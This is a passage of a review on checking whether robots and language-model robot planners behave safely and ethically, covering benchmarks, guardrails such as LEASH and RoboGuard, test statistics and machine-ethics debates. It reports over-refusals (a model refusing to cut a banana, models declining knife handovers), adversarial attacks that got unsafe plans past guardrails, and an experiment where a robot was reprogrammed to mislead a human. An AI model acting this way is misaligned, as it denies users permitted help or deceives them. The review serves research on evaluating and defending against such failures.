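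Amending a constitution does not reliably improve it. Five rounds of amendment raised one generated constitution's agreement with human judgements from 79.1% to 86.7%, but ten rounds lowered agreement for Asimov's laws from 85.1% to 81.5%. A language model's amendment may not handle even the case that prompted it, whereas GenEth's learning method guarantees that its principle fits the verdicts it has learned from.

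Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the rules in their constitutions may conflict, and leave finding and resolving these conflicts to future work. The tools that check SLEEC rules could help only after someone translated the constitution into a formal language. One generated rule prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a hospital but would make a home robot nearly useless. Sermanet and colleagues recommend that people review and edit every constitution, and say that theirs are not for deployments that need safety guarantees.

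### What the ASIMOV scores measure

The same process supplied questions for a test called the ASIMOV Benchmark. Some use the altered pictures, some come from US hospital injury reports, and others present moral dilemmas. In one injury question, a school caretaker has just mopped a hallway, and the model must judge the instruction to leave without putting up warning signs. Other questions depend on a photograph, because whether it is dangerous to place a finger under an object depends on the situation shown.

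The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, and people judged whether 1,140 of them were undesirable. Their judgements are the expected answers, so the score measures how often the model agrees with them. These are some of the results for one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Length | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 characters | 85.1% |
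| "Do no harm" | 3 words | 86.3% |
| 128 generated rules, after ten rounds of amendment | 297,982 characters | 87.7% |
| Two lines about being a good person, after one round | 929 characters | 88.8% |

The constitutions appear to help, but the comparison favours them. The model had to say whether an instruction violated the constitution if it was given one, and otherwise whether the instruction was undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues consider a more ambiguous question. With 1,140 judgements, a score near 87% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the best of the 339 constitutions compared probably owes part of its lead to luck. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that the high score for "Do no harm" may reflect the model's own judgement more than the rule itself.

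Longer constitutions did better in adversarial tests, in which someone deliberately tries to make the model misbehave. Sermanet and colleagues' best result, 84.3%, is an average of ordinary and adversarial scores, and it came from the constitution of nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. One of their main arguments for constitutions is that people can read and correct them, but few residents or nurses would read one this long.

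Even a perfect score would show only that the model's judgments of written instructions match people's. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues count only the banana refusal as a mistake, because people disagree about the egg.

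### Later tests and the robot models of 2026

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the ASIMOV benchmark, with 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 pictures. Five people answered the questions about each scenario and video, and the researchers removed items on which the answers differed too much. This makes the expected answers more reliable, but it also removes cases where people's values differ. ASIMOV-2.0 can therefore show that a model is ignorant of common dangers, but not whether it handles contested choices well.

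The picture test comes closest to measuring whether a model follows a rule. For example, a model is told that its robot can lift 10 kilograms with each arm and nothing over 20 kilograms, and must then point to the objects it may lift. Pointing to any forbidden object counts as a violation. The leading models of September 2025 broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The three largest did much better at recognising the most likely injury in a written scenario, averaging 92.3%, so knowing that heavy objects cause injuries is evidently easier than applying a weight limit to the objects in a picture.

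Google DeepMind released newer robot models on July 30, 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planning model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and restarted it once the area was clear. The company introduced a third test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with this release. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists the four abilities that ASIMOV-Agentic covers: refusing tasks that break operating limits, stopping the robot in an emergency, withholding tasks that the motor-control model is unlikely to manage, and asking a person when an instruction is unclear.

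Tests of whether a robot refuses, stops or asks are more relevant to its work than tests of how it labels instructions, but the results are still success rates on chosen cases. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which predates the release, describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A language model may also be the wrong tool for enforcing this rule. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) points out that a simple monitor can enforce a limit such as halting when someone is within half a metre. It tests language models on such limits anyway, arguing that a model that can't reliably obey a numerical limit shouldn't be trusted with vaguer goals.

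Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately show whether a model understands hazards and makes safe decisions. Their test therefore includes 540 tasks that unfold over time, alongside 1,092 based on a single moment.

### Current models with a robot arm

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested what current models do when they control a robot arm. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. In some tasks the request itself is dangerous, such as putting a phone in water. In others the request is harmless but the obvious way to carry it out is dangerous, such as moving a cup straight to its coaster when a laptop lies between them. People judged every outcome. Harm includes creating a danger, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

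The safeguard, also called LEASH, gives the planning model a written safety policy and adds three checks. The first examines the request, the second examines each proposed action, and the third examines each gripper release or pour just before it happens. For every check, a fast AI model takes the same policy and the current camera images and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The software blocks anything that scores at or below a threshold.

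| Planning model | Harm in simulation, without → with LEASH | Harm in 13 physical tasks, without → with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 5 → 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 2 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 3 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | 10 → 5 |

The safeguard clearly reduced harm, and it added less than 2% to the average running time for the two models that Zhu and colleagues measured. But it did not make the planners obey the policy, and Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore it in some simulated runs. Some of the harm from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from unstable movement, which a rule about which action to choose would not prevent.

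The zeros for the physical robot are encouraging but rest on few trials. A robot that caused harm in one task out of five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of completing 13 trials without causing any. It is also unclear how much the checks contributed, because Zhu and colleagues did not test them separately from the written policy, since the extra runs would have cost too much. In simulation, the request check blocked about half of the unsafe requests, and the planner, which had been given the policy, refused the rest. For the two strongest GPT models, more than 99.9% of the actions that the later checks approved were safe. But a check that approved everything would score nearly as well if the planner rarely proposed anything dangerous.

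With LEASH, the four models that caused no physical harm each completed 11 of the 13 tasks safely. None completed the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. Some declined, and others moved the knife far from the person without handing it over. In simulation, the GPT models rarely declined such tasks. Excessive caution is safer than carelessness here, but a care robot has to be able to work near people.

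### From general rules to formulas

LEASH relies on an AI model's judgement at every check. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, replaces part of that judgement with logic. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) had already described a system that used temporal logic to constrain robots controlled by language models. Ravichandran and colleagues note that such methods typically need people to write the constraints by hand, which prevents their use in unfamiliar places.

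RoboGuard starts with three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. It works out what they require in the robot's present surroundings:

1. The robot updates its map, which lists places, the routes between them and the objects in each place.
2. A second language model receives the rules, the map and a list of the robot's functions, but not the user's request. It reasons through each rule in turn and writes temporal-logic formulas about specific actions.
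3. The software joins these into one formula, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, which requires all of them to hold.
4. A program converts φ_safe into an *automaton*, a set of states with a transition for each action, and runs the planner's proposed actions through it in order.
5. If the automaton finishes in an acceptable state, the plan goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise the program returns φ_safe in place of the plan.

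Suppose a user tells the robot to run into someone, and the map shows that person in the kitchen. The second model might write

□¬goto(kitchen)

The robot is then never allowed to go to the kitchen. If the plan is to visit the corridor and then the kitchen, the automaton accepts the first action and rejects the second.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe RoboGuard as following the original plan as far as safety allows, but the printed algorithm returns either the whole plan or only the safety formula. It therefore drops the harmless trip to the corridor, and a robot could satisfy the formula by standing still.

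Tests of RoboGuard covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone. In simulated adversarial tests, it reduced the share of unsafe plans that were carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%. When users asked directly for something harmful, the unguarded planner complied 1.3% of the time, and RoboGuard reduced this to 0.2%. In tests on a real wheeled robot, it stopped every unsafe plan.

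Safe tasks succeeded every time, with or without RoboGuard. But the evaluation included only ten, which involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. Requests that resemble harmful ones, such as fetching a hammer for a carpenter, would better test whether RoboGuard is too cautious.

Other guardrails differ in what they check. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes RoboSafe, which runs automatically generated checks on proposed actions and recent history, then blocks an action or triggers replanning. It also describes CORE, which marks out safety regions from camera images and filters the commands sent to the motors. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SAFE-SMART, which translates written safety requirements into temporal logic and checks the robot's path afterwards.

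### Which step has a proof

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that whatever plan the language model proposes, RoboGuard's output satisfies φ_safe. This covers plans that nobody has tested, which a benchmark score cannot do. But it applies to only one link in a longer chain:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| From the surroundings to the map | Assumed to be accurate |
| From the rules and map to φ_safe | A language model's judgement, with a measured error rate |
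| From the proposed plan to a plan that satisfies φ_safe | Proof |
| From the approved plan to movement | The robot's ordinary controller |

The robot's safety depends largely on the unproved second step. In one set of adversarial tests, 4.3% of attempts to produce unsafe behaviour succeeded. The rate rose to 12.8% when the researchers stopped the second model from reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random, although the theorem held in all three versions. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the failures to missing or wrong formulas, for instance when the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon.

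RoboGuard's 2.3% is therefore a test result, like an ASIMOV score, even though the system contains a proof. The figure measures the second and third steps together, on cases the researchers chose and judged by their view of what counts as harmful. Neither the proof nor the score shows that the three rules are the right ones.

The proof still helps engineers locate faults. If an unsafe plan gets through and the software matches the algorithm, the fault must be in the formula or the map, both of which people can read. When a LEASH check approves something dangerous, engineers have only a score to examine. In a building that rarely changes, people could also approve RoboGuard's formulas before the robot starts work. That would make RoboGuard more like the verified ethical layers, whose rules people write in advance, but it could no longer respond to a new scene, such as a person walking into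 the kitchen.

### Harms that appear only in comparison

All these systems judge one request or plan at a time, and discrimination can be impossible to see in a single case. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Andrew Hundt and co-authors whose title warns that robots driven by language models risk "enacting discrimination, violence, and unlawful actions", but RoboRisk's own categories do not include discrimination.

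Suppose a robot brings a kitchen knife to one resident but refuses the same request from another because of his accent. Neither safely handing over the knife nor politely refusing breaks a rule. The unfairness lies in the difference between the two responses, which an ordinary temporal-logic formula cannot express because it describes a single sequence of events. To detect the unfairness, researchers would have to repeat the same request with different people and compare how often the robot helps.

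## What can experiments with robots show?

Experiments are the main way to find out whether a real robot behaves as the rules require, because proofs about its decision program do not settle this. However, an experiment can reveal only the failures that its set-up allows. If a tracking system gives the robot everyone's position, the trials cannot show whether the robot would overlook someone without it.

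### What each test could have exposed

Five of the six tests in the table involved an ethical layer or a safety supervisor, and none of those five included a human user. In the sixth, reported in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016), a robot handed an object to volunteers.

| Test | In place of the user | Source of perception | Trials | Who set the expected answers | Failure it could expose |
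|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-puck robots with two people in danger | Two e-pucks | Motion tracking | 33 | Researchers: nobody falls into the hole | Hesitating between two people |
| Bremner and colleagues' NAO humanoid | Another NAO | Four tracking cameras | 5 reported | Researchers, from Asimov's laws | Letting the human walk into danger |
| SLEEC@run.time on a small wheeled robot | Nobody | None; a program set the conditions | 750 | Researchers, from the rules' formal meaning | Coding errors |
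| Self-negotiation in simulation | Ten fictional users | None; profiles supplied the facts | 90 | Researchers, from the users' rankings | Errors in the negotiation program |
| Safe-ROS on a wheeled robot | Cones and barrels | The robot's laser scanner | Not reported | Researchers: the robot stops | Failing to stop for a visible obstacle |
| Webster and colleagues' BERT 2 humanoid | Ten volunteers | Motion tracking and finger sensors | 100 | Researchers, from videos and recordings | Dropping the object or misreading the person |

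Some of these set-ups made the robot's task easier. In the NAO trials, the ethical robot walked at about 4 centimetres per second, twice as fast as the robot playing the human. Bremner and colleagues chose these speeds to give the ethical robot more places to intercept, so the trials did not test whether it could catch someone faster than itself.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* explains that the researchers tested SLEEC@run.time on a wheeled robot instead of an assistive one partly to keep the robot's own perception from influencing the simulated conditions. Isolating the robot's decisions from its perception is a sensible way to test whether those decisions are correct, but it provides no evidence about whether the robot would notice that a patient had stopped exercising.

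### Where the expected answers come from

The expected answers for the 750 SLEEC@run.time cases came from the rules themselves, so any mistake in the rules appears in both the output and the expected answer. Full agreement therefore shows that the rules were coded correctly, but not that the robot's behaviour is ethical, and testing more cases would not change that. The researchers acknowledge that the rules may miss some ethically relevant situations, which they list as a threat to the validity of their results.

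*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor that rates the danger when a robot and a person work together and selects a response. The researchers ran it on seven situations, ranging from a robot working alone to an emergency, and compared the results with properties they had already proved about the monitor, so the tests could hardly have failed. The tests show how the monitor works but add little evidence that its danger ratings are right.

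A more independent test would give nurses the same cases, without the rules, and ask what the robot should do. If a nurse's answer differed from the robot's, a rule might be bad, or the nurse might be mistaken or hold an unusual view. The ASIMOV scores for language models are based on human judgements of this kind, so they can show when a constitution gives answers most people reject.

### How much a clean record proves

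Suppose a robot fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

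These bounds hold only for trials drawn at random from the conditions of interest. The 750 cases were random, but a program generated their conditions, and real patients would produce a different mix. The researchers picked one representative run of each situation for the five NAO trials rather than sampling at random, so even the 45% bound may be too favourable. The bound does not apply to the 90 negotiations, which covered every pairing of ten fictional users in both orders. They show the outcomes for those ten users but provide no statistical evidence about anyone else.

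Even a small failure rate makes an eventual failure likely over many decisions. If each decision fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.4%, which the 750 clean cases cannot rule out, a robot that made 100 decisions a day would make at least one wrong decision on about a third of days.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same formula to show why testing cannot establish the reliability expected of systems such as aircraft controls. Suppose a system must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If it just met this requirement, engineers testing one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

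Butler and Finelli also reject two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one program, they calculate that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have several teams write the same program and choose each output by a vote among the versions. This works only if the versions rarely fail together, but in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

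The argument is weaker for decisions that arise rarely and are quick to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though this is unlikely to be practical in every case.

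A care robot's response to a fall could be such a decision. SLEEC@run.time took about 76 milliseconds per case, so 30,000 cases would take under 40 minutes. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. A nurse who spent one minute on each case would need 500 hours. Checking many answers takes little time mainly when the rules supply the expected answers, and such tests cannot reveal a bad rule.

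### One handover, three methods

Webster and colleagues tried to overcome the limits of formal models, simulations and physical trials by checking their results against one another, an approach they call *corroborative verification and validation*. A formal model can cover every possible sequence of events but leaves out most physical detail. Physical trials include that detail but cover few cases, and simulation falls between the two in both respects. If the results differ, the researchers look for a mistake in the models, the requirements or the tools.

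The robot BERT 2 hands a table leg to a co-worker only when the person's gaze, hand position and pull are all correct. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed, which might suit a factory. A weaker version for research required 60%.

| Stage | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| Formal model with guessed sensor accuracy | Almost 100% |
| Simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Physical trials, 100 with ten volunteers | 88% |
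| Simulation after corrections, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| Formal model with measured sensor errors | Almost 100% |
| Same model, but one reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
| Same model, with grip failures added | 88.2% |
| Same model, with a software crash added | 88.0% |

The formal model and the simulation disagreed because the robot sometimes dropped the leg in the simulation, which nobody had considered when building the model. The researchers then had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times. It dropped the leg 3 times, so the simulation's drop rate of 20% was much too high.

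In the physical trials, 12 handovers failed. The robot dropped the leg twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times and lost track of the hand's position three times. To correct the simulation, the researchers replaced default values for weight, materials and joint limits with more realistic ones. They also made the simulated tracking system lose the leg occasionally and, by trial and error, lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1.

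Adding the measured sensor errors to the formal model made almost no difference at first. The modelled sensors could repeat readings until the robot timed out after 100 seconds, so a single wrong reading rarely mattered. But the error rates had been measured per handover, not per reading. When the model allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, the result dropped to 90%.

The corrected simulation also revealed a new fault. In one of the 500 runs, the movement planner did not respond in time, and the robot's program crashed because it could not handle the delay. If the real robot crashed equally often, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no crash in 100 physical trials.

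These discoveries are the best evidence for the method. The final agreement at about 88% is much weaker evidence, because the researchers had adjusted both models using data from the physical trials. The formal model's last result is simply the product of four success rates, for sensing the pull, sensing the hand, gripping and not crashing:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The first three of these rates came from the trials, so the product was bound to be close to 88%. A stronger test would have been to predict the success rate for new volunteers or a different object before running the trials. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the trials alone would have given a similar figure, but argue that agreement between the methods increases confidence in it.

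The trials show that the robot did not meet the factory requirement. It succeeded in 88 of 100 trials, so the 95% range for its true success rate is about 80% to 94% if the trials were independent. They may not have been, because two of the ten volunteers accounted for seven of the 12 failures. The researchers attributed every missed pull to a volunteer pulling more gently than usual. All the volunteers said they had no disability that would affect the task, so the robot might do worse with a frail person.

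The three methods did not agree on all the other requirements. For example, the robot must hand over the leg if the person is ready. It failed to do so in 10 of 98 physical trials but in none of 446 simulated ones. The results differed because the researchers judged readiness by observation in the physical trials, whereas the checking program in the simulation counted the person as ready only when the sensors indicated it. A sensor error could therefore never count as a failure in the simulation.

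The opposite requirement, that the robot must not let go unless the person is ready, is closer to an ethical rule about avoiding harm. No physical trial tested it, because the volunteers were always ready. The formal model gave a 100% probability that the robot would comply. But the researchers had no data on how often the sensors wrongly indicate that a person is ready, and had set that rate to zero.

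The physical trials also exposed a safety fault. The robot broke its speed limit at the start of 20 of the 98 trials, and it did the same in 63 of the 500 simulated runs. (The paper's text gives 78 instead of 20, but 78 is the number of physical trials the robot passed.) The formal model could not have revealed this fault because it did not include speeds.

### Making sure the tests reach the rules

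A rule can pass hundreds of tests only because the conditions that trigger it never arise. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) cites an observation that robotics researchers often underreport the adequacy of their tests or define it inconsistently.

*Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) proposed using a method of the same name from microchip design. Software generates tests, runs them in simulation, checks the results and records which requirements and parts of the program the tests have reached. Engineers then aim new tests at whatever the earlier ones missed.

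The same researchers applied an extended version to BERT 2's handover program in *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015). They generated tests in three ways:

- **Random:** 100 tests chose the simulated person's actions at random. In most of them, the person did not follow the steps of a handover.
- **Constrained:** Another 100 tests were also random, except that the person always activated the robot.
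- **Model-based:** A model checker searched a model of the handover for sequences of events that would trigger particular requirements. The researchers turned four of these sequences into tests.

None of the 200 random and constrained tests triggered the requirement to release the object when all three sensor readings are correct, so they did not show whether the program achieves its main purpose. They also never triggered the requirement that the robot's hand move slower than 250 millimetres per second if it hits the person. The four model-based tests triggered every requirement, and in one the robot hit the person while moving faster than the limit.

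Two of the random tests still revealed a fault that neither the constrained nor the model-based tests found. The robot closed its gripper when the person's hand was within 5 centimetres, which broke another requirement. Modelling people who follow the procedure helps engineers test parts of a program that are hard to reach, but it can miss failures caused by people who ignore the procedure.

Ethical rules need both kinds of test. The home robot's repaired fall and fire rules can still conflict if the smoke alarm sounds between one and two minutes before a person falls and refuses help. If a tester placed the alarm and the fall at random times within an hour, about 1.6% of tests would have this timing, so a set of 100 tests would have about a one-in-five chance of missing it. A test generator that worked from the rules could target this timing directly.

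### Tests with people

Researchers have good reason to use robots as stand-ins for people, since nobody should let a frail volunteer fall to see whether a robot calls for help. But a stand-in robot cannot feel patronised, change its mind or object to how another robot treats it.

Only a few studies have asked people to judge or interact with robots designed to take ethics or values into account. One is the video study of Arkin's mediator robot. Another, *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), describes laboratory experiments on how robots' awareness of values affects people in a decision-making task. The participants were 17 students and researchers at Ghent University, with an average age of about 28. The experimenters had invited them in person, and they all worked or studied in the building where the experiment took place.

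Such experiments can show how people respond to a robot, which tests with a stand-in cannot. But participants recruited by the researchers may be unusually cooperative. These participants had also read a description of the study's purpose beforehand, which could affect whether they go along with a robot.

The sample is also small. If all 17 people in a study this size approved of a robot's behaviour, up to 16% of similar people could still disapprove, according to the formula for clean trials. The formula gives no bound for care-home residents, who are much older and might have to live with the robot every day.

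## Can anyone verify that the rules themselves are right?

Ideally, engineers would verify that a robot always does the right thing. In temporal logic the requirement looks simple:

□(chosen(a) → right(a))

But a model checker cannot evaluate this formula until someone defines "right" for every situation the robot could meet. Dennis and Fisher point out that some dilemmas have no agreed answer. Their main examples are the trolley problems, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced. People who would divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one often refuse to kill one person to provide organs for five patients, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Small changes to the story change people's answers, and people disagree about many versions.

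### Two kinds of property that engineers can check

Dennis and Fisher suggest two more modest goals. An *implementation property* states that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, usually by always choosing the action the theory ranks as least bad. The proofs about the NAO robot and Asimov's laws are of this kind. A *scenario property* states what the system should do in a situation with an accepted answer. The smart home's scenario property was that it always attempts an evacuation during a fire, whatever the time of day.

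An implementation property refers to the theory but not to a particular action, so a system can satisfy it whether the theory is good or bad. A scenario property can expose a fault in the theory because it specifies the action without referring to the theory. The smart home that stayed inactive during a fire had applied the doctrine of double effect correctly, but it failed the scenario property.

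Dennis and Fisher compare the two classes to verification and validation, but scenario properties provide only a limited form of validation. A model checker can cover every combination of background facts within a scenario. However, people have to choose the scenarios, and the method works only for those with an accepted answer. Everyone agrees that people should leave a burning house, but nobody can write a similar property for a resident who refuses help after a fall until someone decides how long the robot should respect the refusal.

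### Why approval by stakeholders is not enough

A common response to moral disagreement is to ask the people affected for their values and build those into the robot. If engineers write the rules explicitly, stakeholders can read and approve them. The program is then arguably correct by construction, so there is nothing left to verify.

Dennis and Fisher reject this argument because of the smart home's failure to evacuate. A robot acts on everything its rules imply, which can include behaviour that stakeholders did not foresee when they approved the rules.

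More careful interviews might catch such faults, but they are not always possible, for instance when a system learns its users' values after delivery. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a system could store what it learns as readable rules, recheck them against standard scenarios while it runs, and flag preferences that seem contrary to standard ethics. This should catch a learned rule that leaves people in a fire. It is less clear how the system should handle a user's refusal of hospital treatment on religious grounds, and whoever writes the standard scenarios decides whether that counts as an error.

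### Five ethicists and 28 dilemmas

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a machine's answers to dilemmas with those of ethicists. The multiple-choice questions covered four areas: reminding patients to take medication, responding to a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists gave 140 answers, which fits a total of 28 questions, although the paper reports 28 in each area. Of those answers, 123 (88%) matched GenEth's. Each ethicist agreed with GenEth on between 75% and 100% of the questions, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

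The 88% is somewhat inflated. The ethicist who agreed every time was the one working on the project, and without those answers the rate is 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also cases GenEth had learned from, and its method guarantees that it reproduces the verdicts it was given. Agreement on these questions shows that other ethicists share those verdicts, but not that the principles extend to new cases. Only two of the eight driving questions were new, and neither involved a driver who leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian, the kind of case the driving principle gets wrong.

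Anderson and Anderson do not say how many answers must match, beyond "a significant number". They expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would improve agreement. The rewording might clear up misunderstandings, but it might also steer the ethicists towards the features GenEth already uses.

The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive area. But the home robot's fall rule already raises a similar question, because it has to specify what happens after someone refuses help.

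Future users, rather than ethicists, could judge whether the rules are right. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Poulsen reports a study with 102 participants, which found that a care robot adapting to each user's values was acceptable and usable. Such results need careful interpretation, because people can accept things they should not. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) gives the example of location tracking, which people put up with on their phones.

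### When the people affected disagree

The four academics who reviewed the rehabilitation robot's rules disagreed about the reason for one of them, and a larger, more varied group would probably disagree about more. Calinescu and colleagues list such disagreement as an open problem. Stakeholders can interpret the same value differently, and values can conflict, as when transparency reduces a user's privacy. They call for ways for stakeholders to deliberate and agree on a ranking of values, with formal criteria for when to stop. They also cite Alan Turing's 1950 remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable situation, which makes it hard to tell when a robot's rules have enough exceptions.

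Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* that courts, votes and public consultations produce compromises that people accept even when they disagree in principle. If a robot's rules came from such a process, the evidence that they are ethically adequate would partly concern who took part and how they decided. For the one-minute limit on emergency calls, it would matter whether residents had a say, or only engineers and relatives. A fair process can still produce a bad rule, so scenario properties would remain useful.

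When ethicists disagree about a case, GenEth can show whether they see different features in it, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently. Anderson and Anderson prefer to leave such cases to people, but this is harder for a robot standing beside someone who has fallen, because the robot would be making a decision even by waiting.

### A helpful robot made hostile

Even if people agree on good values for a robot, someone can replace them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that helps its owner win a shell game, in which players guess which cup hides a ball. In the laboratory version, two NAO robots shared an arena with two marked spots as answer buttons. One robot played the human and walked towards a button without knowing whether it was correct, while the other, the assistant, knew the answer. About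 once a second, the assistant predicted the results of standing still, walking to either button or pointing at either button, assuming the human would follow its advice.

The assistant's ethical layer scored each outcome for the human (h) and for the robot (r) by how far each would end up from the wrong button. A single line of code determined which score it maximised:

| Version | Score it maximised | What the robot did |
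|---|---|---|
| Helpful | h | Pointed out the correct button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | r | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human chose |
| Aggressive | −h | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the correct one |

The aggressive robot gained nothing from misleading the human. All three versions satisfy the implementation property "always choose the option with the highest score". The competitive and aggressive versions would violate a scenario property requiring the robot to correct a human who is heading for the wrong button, but someone would have to check the program again after the change to detect this.

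Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes it easier to build unethical ones, because helping and harming people both require knowing what they want and how they will react. The experiment supports this for layers that can start actions themselves. A governor that can only veto is less useful to an attacker. Reversing its rules could make it allow harmful actions and block harmless ones, but the controller would still have to generate the harmful actions.

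As a safeguard, the robot could check its rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and they call for regulation and legislation. Even a successful check would confirm only that the robot has the approved rules, which could be bad.

### Can ethics be written down?

Some critics doubt that anyone could write adequate rules. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that programming a machine to reason morally requires an account of how anyone can know what is right, and that every such account faces serious objections. The consistency that supporters of machine ethics often praise in machines is a benefit only if the standard is correct, because a robot with a bad rule will apply it every time.

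Cave and colleagues describe a related difficulty posed by *value pluralism*, the view that there are several basic values and that some conflicts between them have no solution. If this view is right, possible actions have only a *partial ordering*, in which some pairs cannot be ranked. Such pairs are not simply tied. If respecting a refusal and protecting someone's health were exactly equal in value, a slightly larger health benefit would settle the matter, but if the two are incomparable, it might not. The uncrewed aircraft's program cannot represent incomparable principles, because its definition of an ethical policy requires every pair of principles to be either ranked or equal.

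Anderson and Anderson reply that ethicists agree about many particular cases, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher concede that, without an agreed moral framework, reasoning based on ethical features can probably do no better than reach the right outcome most of the time. That may be good enough for many uses, but it does not guarantee ethical adequacy.

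Ethical reasoning is also hardest to check in the situations that require it. Cave and colleagues point out that a factory whose machines must stop when a person enters needs no significant ethical reasoning, however hard it is to detect the person, because the rule is complete. A machine needs such reasoning when ethicists cannot write a complete rule and the situations are too varied to list in advance. Engineers are then least likely to have an expected answer to check against. Most of the verified programs are closer to the factory, because people had already settled the difficult questions by choosing a ranking or a threshold.

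### Safe robots or ethical robots?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to calling robots "moral" because the word invites people to believe that a robot cares about them, which may help sales but deceives users. They argue that if the aim is to prevent harm, developers should call their robots safe, since nobody calls a lawnmower moral because it has a guard or a lift moral because it has door sensors. They propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

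They also deny that machines in serious situations need a moral role. Their example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack, while a human operator decides what to do. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2020) similarly argues that keeping robots out of situations that demand moral competence is more responsible than trying to make them ethical. Sharkey sees some value in both approaches, however.

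Poulsen and colleagues, a group of machine ethicists and commentators that includes Winfield and both Andersons, answer these criticisms individually and do not always agree. Fossa replies that Corti only supports a human decision. If developers fully automate a task that requires moral judgement from people, they have delegated a moral role whether or not they program anything for it. The Andersons reply that ethics involves more than preventing harm. For example, a robot might rightly push a child over, causing a minor injury, to keep the child out of a car's path. They agree that deceiving vulnerable people about a robot's feelings is wrong, and they want a machine's designers and builders to be blamed for its unethical behaviour.

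Winfield considered the moratorium premature because in 2019 the only explicit ethical agents were a few laboratory prototypes. But he was sceptical about using such machines in the real world, and said they would need public consultation and stricter oversight than ordinary robots.

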